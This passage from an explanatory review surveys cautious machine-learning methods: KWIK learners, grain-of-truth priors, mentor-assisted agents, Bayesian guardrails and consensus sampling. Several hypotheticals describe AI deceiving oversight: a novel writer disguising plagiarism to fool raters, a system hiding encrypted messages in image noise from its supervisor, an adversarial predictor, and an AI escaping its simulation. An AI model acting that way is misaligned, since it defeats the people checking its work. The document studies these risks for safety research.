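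The agenda proposes work on both limits. The first proposal is to extend KWIK to richer classes such as neural networks, which would probably require different statistical assumptions. (In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues later found experimentally that pretraining makes models better at choosing which ambiguous examples to ask about, although this comes with no KWIK-style guarantee.) The second is to build a learner that outputs ⊥ when it notices that none of its hypotheses can model what it sees. Taylor and colleagues did not think agnostic KWIK was good enough, because it can require a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions even when the class is linear. They also suggest that a system could represent ambiguity as a single joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, rather than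 as disagreement between separate hypotheses.

### A grain of truth

Taylor pursued a version of this last idea in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk that MIRI published in 2017. Taylor says of realizability that "the actual universe won't be in your hypothesis class," because hypotheses have to fit in your head, and proposes a Bayesian replacement.

Let *f* be a function that gives every input the label 0 or 1. The system starts with a prior Q, which assigns a probability to each such function. Q is wrong in some way, and there is an unknown "true" prior P. The aim is for the system to do almost as well, on average over P, as it would if it knew P. Without some link between the two priors this is hopeless, so Taylor assumes that for every *f*

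Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*)/*k*.

This is the grain-of-truth assumption. Equivalently, Q is a mixture of P, with weight 1/*k*, and some other distribution, however bad, with the remaining weight.

One benefit of this is a limit on risk. Suppose a policy has probability *q* under Q of ever causing a catastrophe. No function has more than *k* times as much weight under P as under Q, so the probability under P is at most *kq*. With *k* = 1,000, operators who will accept a risk of one in a million can insist on one in a billion under Q, which is the only prior they have. But the system will also reject, or ask about, many safe policies.

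The assumption also limits how long the bad part of the mixture can mislead the system. Suppose the system sees the correct label after every prediction and incurs a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave that label. Its total penalty exceeds that of a system that knew P by at most log₂ *k*, however many predictions it makes. For *k* = 1,000, this is about 10 bits. But the system could incur all 10 bits in a single prediction, by giving a probability of one in a thousand to a label that had probability 1 under P. If the question was whether an action is safe, that one error could be catastrophic. So although the system learns quickly overall, it still has to work out which predictions to check before acting on them.

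The assumption is weaker than realizability. KWIK needs a hypothesis that gives the right probability for every input, whereas here one component of the prior has to be a reasonable set of beliefs, which can themselves be uncertain. However, nobody can measure *k*, and a large *k* makes the guarantees weak. Taylor described the work as unfinished. Initial results suggested that a system could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophes in at least some settings, such as supervised learning where the inputs arrive one at a time.

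The agenda refers readers to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for more on this setup. In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano considers a system that predicts how a human would answer 100,000 questions a day, when the human has time to answer only one. The day goes badly unless all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. The article gives an example in which the predictor puts half its weight on a good model and half on an adversarial one, which disagrees with the good model only in a few strategically chosen situations. One human answer in such a situation eliminates the bad model. But if a single question a day is of this kind and the human checks questions at random, reaching one takes an average of 100,000 days, or about 270 years. An enumeration learner would find such a question immediately by comparing the two models, but this predictor is opaque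 and cannot simply list its hypotheses.

### Learning to avoid catastrophes

The published talk mentions further work by Christiano and results by Taylor and Ryan Carey. Some of this work is quite far from KWIK. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) considers an agent that can ask during training whether a course of action would be catastrophic. It can't ask while it acts, because nobody has time to review each decision, and a single catastrophe in the real world counts as failure.

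One solution in principle is to search every possible environment, before each real episode, for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add what happened to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. A competent learner would need only a limited number of corrections, but the search takes exponential time. Christiano therefore suggests training a second agent to look for situations in which the first one fails, an idea he develops in a post called "Red Teams." He does not think this can work on its own, because the second agent may miss a situation that later arises.

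The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader of the post objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does, so the judge would have to assess the agent's decisions as well.

Taylor and Carey's results appeared as a series of forum posts. Each post credits the idea to Taylor, so Carey evidently wrote them up. The first, *Online Learning 1*, subtitled "Bias-detecting online learners," has little to do with ⊥. Its experts suggest corrections to the learner's prediction, and the learner looks for a prediction at which these corrections, weighted by each expert's past success, cancel out. Suppose one expert always moves a forecast halfway toward 1 and the other halfway toward 0. If the first has 70% of the weight,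 the learner predicts 0.7. Over time, the learner's total loss is nearly as low as if it had followed the best expert's corrections, but a single prediction can still be badly wrong. Comments on the post also point out that finding the balancing prediction can be computationally hard and that Blum and Mansour had introduced a very similar idea in 2007.

*Online Learning 2* applies the grain-of-truth assumption to rare catastrophes. The learner tests several policies in a phase where failures do no harm, then chooses one to deploy. Suppose a policy fails only on one kind of input, which occurs once in a billion cases. Random testing would need about a billion trials to find the failure. If the learner instead picks test inputs using a guess about where the policy's catastrophes lie, and the guess gives that input at least 1% of its weight, about 100 trials are enough on average. The post acknowledges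 that a guess this good may be very hard to find for every policy, and that testing is not harmless if the AI system can escape from its simulation.

The third post, *Online Learning 3*, subtitled "Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes," removes the separate testing phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several options and either checks it, which reveals its reward and risk but earns nothing, or acts on it, which earns the payoff but reveals nothing. A KWIK learner faces a similar choice. The payoff is the reward minus a risk penalty so large that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of catastrophe might cancel a full unit of reward.

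With standard methods, the regret (the shortfall compared with always using the best option) would grow with the size of that penalty. The post gives a learner that checks more often when it estimates that an option is risky, and always checks when the risk is too high. With high probability, its regret and its number of checks over T rounds are both of order T^(5/6), no matter how large the penalty. Ignoring constants, the learner would check in one round out of ten over a million rounds, and one out of a hundred over a trillion.

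Like a KWIK learner, this one needs help less and less often. But the method relies on two generous assumptions. One is that some option is always safe, which is false for a self-driving car that cannot avoid harm just by stopping. The other is that the learner already has estimates of how often it should check each choice. These estimates must never be too low, and overall they must not be much too high. Getting them is much of the difficulty of recognizing a dangerous case.

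### When the human cannot judge

In KWIK, the human's label counts as the truth. MIRI defines the correct answer for a picture, in the talk, as the probability that a human will label it a cat. Trusting the label works for cats, but it fails in an example from Taylor and colleagues' agenda, where a system that writes novels can disguise plagiarism well enough that a human reader will not notice.

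Suppose the system has two hypotheses, that the user wants an original novel and that the user wants one that only has to look original. The hypotheses disagree about a disguised copy, so the system outputs ⊥ and shows the book to the human, who likes it and labels it "good." Because of this one wrong label, enumeration deletes the first hypothesis, which was correct. Realizability held at the start but no longer does, and the system will now plagiarize without asking. Averaging over several readers doesn't help if the disguise fools all of them.

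Even a supervisor more intelligent than the system may be unable to evaluate its output. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws cat pictures and hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of the images, where there would normally be random noise. Without the recipient's private key, the supervisor cannot tell the messages from noise.

The agenda treats this as a separate topic, informed oversight. One proposal is for the system to submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books that a novel draws on. MIRI doesn't know what kind of report would expose forms of cheating that nobody has thought of. Christiano accepts that a human judge is adequate only for weak AI systems. For powerful ones, he proposes a team of humans and AIs that is more competent than the system in training and has already solved informed oversight. This answer is coherent, but it makes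 the KWIK part of the plan depend on solving informed oversight, which may be the harder problem.

Another possibility is to let the human say "I don't know" too. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyzes people who decline difficult questions until they have seen enough to decide, and shows that active learning still works but needs more queries. This helps when people realize that they cannot judge a case, but the reader of the plagiarized novel doesn't realize it.

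Even a competent human may not be available at the right moment. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a forum post that uses KWIK-style algorithms, discusses what happens when predictors disagree and the system cannot safely pause. It proposes a partial solution in which the system searches ahead for questions on which the predictors will disagree and asks the human early. The search has to be fairly weak, since a powerful one might let a bad predictor choose questions designed to manipulate the human.

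### What became of the agenda

MIRI soon turned to other work. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rated its recent progress by area on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It counted most work on the machine learning agenda under two areas, error tolerance and value specification. For 2016, error tolerance scored 1 and value specification scored 2, although MIRI had predicted 3 for both. Logical uncertainty, a topic from the older agenda, scored 5. For 2017, MIRI predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification. These scores also cover other research and partly reflect how many hours MIRI put in, so we can't tell from them whether inductive ambiguity identification was too hard or got too little attention.

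By then, Taylor and two colleagues were instead studying whether certain idealized prediction methods could give rise to misaligned agents. MIRI also planned to keep its new exploratory research private until at least late 2017. At the end of that year, MIRI (2017) said it would continue with the older agenda and try some new ideas in software. In 2024, MIRI described its main focus from 2017 to 2020 as a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects, and announced that policy and communications were now its priority.

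## What has later work on cautious learning achieved?

After MIRI turned to other projects, several researchers designed learners that ask a human when they are unsure. Most of this work shares KWIK's idea but developed from other research. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) cites Li and colleagues, but only as one example of theory about acting cautiously under uncertainty. The newer learners have to act while they learn, in a world where some actions do permanent damage, and none of them keeps KWIK's rule against all errors.

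### Bayesian agents with a mentor

An agent such as R-max learns about unfamiliar actions by trying them. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this fails if the world contains traps, which are states that permanently ruin the agent's prospects. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1, and another leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can reliably choose the right one. Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate a decision to an advisor, and writes this as ⊥, as in KWIK. The advisor acts, and the agent sees the action and what happens next.

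The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing the world and the advisor's behavior. At regular intervals it draws one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still in play gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. If so, the agent acts; otherwise it delegates. This test is close to the unanimity test in the enumeration algorithm. It works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so anything the advisor might do is safe. The advisor must also have some minimum chance of taking the best action, which lets the agent learn to do better than the advisor. The agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, so it has a small risk of dropping the true one.

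If the true hypothesis is one of the N, the agent's regret relative to the best possible policy grows at most as H^(3/4) over a horizon of H steps, and the number of delegations grows at most as H^(1/4). Ignoring other factors, over a million steps the agent would lose about 3% of the possible reward and delegate about 30 times. But both bounds also grow as N^(3/2). With 10,000 hypotheses, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon reaches roughly 10²⁴ steps.

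Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to ask a mentor, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts whenever the worst-case reward is zero.

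Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent asking the mentor goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, such as a reactor fire, even if its designers never thought of that event. One possible model of the world matches the true one exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps this model, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero.

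The chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β)/*q*, where *q* is the prior probability of the model that predicts zero reward after E. If *q* is one in a million, lowering this bound to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The same argument covers harmless and beneficial events, so an agent this pessimistic avoids novelty in general. The proof also assumes that the prior gives some probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the number of questions, and their agent can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of models.

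### Imitating a demonstrator

The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses no rewards and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It has a set of models of the demonstrator, each giving a probability for every action in every situation. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each model, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
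2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

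Suppose the agent has kept two models. One gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The lower probabilities for each action are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.7, so the agent asks with probability 0.3. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the agent is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Including the times when the demonstrator steps in, no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if the demonstrator made every decision, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. The true model stays among those kept for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior probability. The designers therefore need to set α well below *w*, which they have to estimate.

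The agent may never stop asking, but its questions become rarer. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a simulated travel agency where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly do not match their tastes. The agent had 531,441 models of the employee. In 20 runs with about 12,300 recommendations each, it asked 487 times on average, and no client quit.

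The theorem is much weaker than this result. It limits the sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking, and for this example, with equal prior weights, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum averaged at most about 487, because cubing a probability never makes it larger. So the theorem shows that the probability of asking falls toward zero, but it does not help predict how soon.

All three agents need the truth to have nonzero prior probability, which is the Bayesian form of realizability. (Taylor's grain-of-truth assumption was an attempt to require less.) Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement often can't be met, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

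### Avoiding catastrophe without a prior

Bayesian updating also often takes too much computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with an assumption about similarity. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a nearly perfect average but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

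Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in the real world we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To reuse an answer for a different input, the agent needs some link between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent faces input *x* and copies what the mentor would do for another input *x*′, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between *x* and *x*′, for some constant L. Their later paper gives the example of X-rays, where a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk does jump at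 3 mm, the encoding of the inputs has to place the two cases far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the encoding, but it has to be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. For example, the inputs could be numbers between 0 and 1, divided into a million equal sections, with a coin toss for each section deciding which of two actions is right there. The payoff lost by taking the wrong action rises from zero at the edges of a section to L/2,000,000 in the middle, so nearby inputs always have similar payoffs. But the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out the right action in another.

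Now let L = 1, and suppose the agent asks 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds with random inputs. It never asks a question in at least 99% of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action lowers its chance of surviving that round by only 0.00000025 on average, but it takes about 50 million wrong actions. Its chance of surviving the whole run is therefore about four in a million.

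The mentor's policy in this example can switch between actions hundreds of thousands of times. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. If the inputs are "smoothed," meaning that the adversary can only choose distributions that are not too concentrated, a finite VC dimension is enough. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.)

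The algorithm follows Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. In each round, Hedge draws a policy at random according to the weights and proposes its action. At random times, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies whose actions differ from the mentor's answer. Before taking a proposed action, the agent also finds the nearest stored input where the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

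Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits how much each mistake adds to the chance of catastrophe. Over a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to that chance. Together they add at most about one percentage point.

With *n*-dimensional inputs, regret falls as T^(−1/(2*n* + 1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)). The results get much worse as *n* increases:

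| Input dimension | Growth in questions | Share of rounds with a question (T = 1 million) | Regret (T = 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | T^(41/42) | 72% | 0.52 |

With ten dimensions, the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls to 10% only after 10⁴² rounds. A useful description of a patient or a busy road would probably need more than ten dimensions.

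This agent makes mistakes, which KWIK forbids. Plaut and colleagues also show that an agent cannot in general avoid all mistakes if it asks in a vanishing share of rounds. In one example, any departure from the mentor's policy is fatal, so local generalization does not hold. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes one action inside some interval and another action outside it. This class has a VC dimension of only 2. But the interval can be small enough that the agent's questions will probably miss it, yet large enough that some input will almost certainly land in it during the run. The bit-string problem is difficult for KWIK for much the same reason. The safety guarantee therefore depends on local generalization, which ensures that the agent's unavoidable mistakes do little harm.

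The assumption of realizability also remains, since the mentor's policy must be in the class of policies the agent starts with. The agent is only about as safe as its mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

### When the agent also wants reward

So far, the agent's only goal has been to avoid catastrophe. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues adds rewards and lets actions change which states the agent can reach. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which resembles Kosoy's trap. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

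Plaut and colleagues define regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but then chooses their own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent falls further behind at every step. Some common definitions of regret would count the agent in Hell as a success, because they compare it with a policy that starts from the agent's current state, and in Hell all actions are equally bad.

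They prove that following a default algorithm and asking in unfamiliar states also works by this stricter measure. In the proof, the payoffs from the catastrophe problem represent certain probabilities of moving between states. An agent that does well for every choice of payoffs must end up in nearly the same states as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward. The lost reward and the number of questions both grow as T^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. At that rate, an agent in ten dimensions would still ask in about half of one million rounds.

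Unlike Kosoy's result, this one covers infinitely many states, which matters because an agent in the real world will rarely see exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances between states perfectly. They suggest that giving the agent some of the mentor's past decisions at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

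### Agreement among models

Disagreement between models can also be a reason to block an action when nobody is there to answer questions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers several theories about the world that all fit the data, one of which is correct. If we average the risk that each theory assigns to an action, the incorrect theories can outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but then a single far-fetched theory could block almost every action.

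Bengio and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as its estimate of risk. For example, if three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 20% and 90%, the products are 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009. The guardrail therefore uses the second theory's estimate of 20%, which is higher than the weighted average of about 2.8%.

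Once the true theory is the most probable, this estimate cannot be too low. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and the chosen theory is no more probable, so it must predict at least as much harm. If the data are i.i.d. and the true theory has a nonzero prior probability, it will eventually become the most probable, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. If the third theory in the example were true, the guardrail would currently estimate the risk at 20% when it was really 90%.

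*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses agreement among generative models to choose an output. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), gives a version for *n* models of which *s* are safe. The program draws a candidate output from the average of all the models' distributions. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all *n* probabilities. Each attempt therefore returns a particular output with a probability equal to the average of its *s* lowest probabilities.

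Suppose there are five models and *s* is 3. Two compromised models produce a harmful output with probability 0.4, and the other three produce it with probability 0.01. Picking a model at random would produce that output about 17% of the time, but each attempt at consensus sampling accepts it only 1% of the time. If the program rejects every candidate in a fixed number of attempts, it tosses a coin to decide whether to output ⊥ or one of the rejected candidates. The 1% limit does not cover this fallback candidate. The models learn nothing from ⊥ here, because it does not lead to a label. If all five models have the same flaw, they can all produce the same harmful output, just as a KWIK learner's hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer when the true rule is not among them.

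### Language models

Developers can train language models to say "I don't know," but this training provides no KWIK-style guarantee. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes one method, tested on a small 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers sample five answers from the model to each training question and give more weight in training to questions it already answers well. If all five answers are wrong, they add an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer in the training data. On HaluEval, a general set of questions, 92% of the answers the trained model marked were wrong, and it marked only 11% of its correct answers. However, only about 30% of its answers were correct overall. Together, these figures imply that more than half of its unmarked answers were wrong. On a set of science questions, where the model answered 63% correctly, about a third of the unmarked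 answers were wrong.
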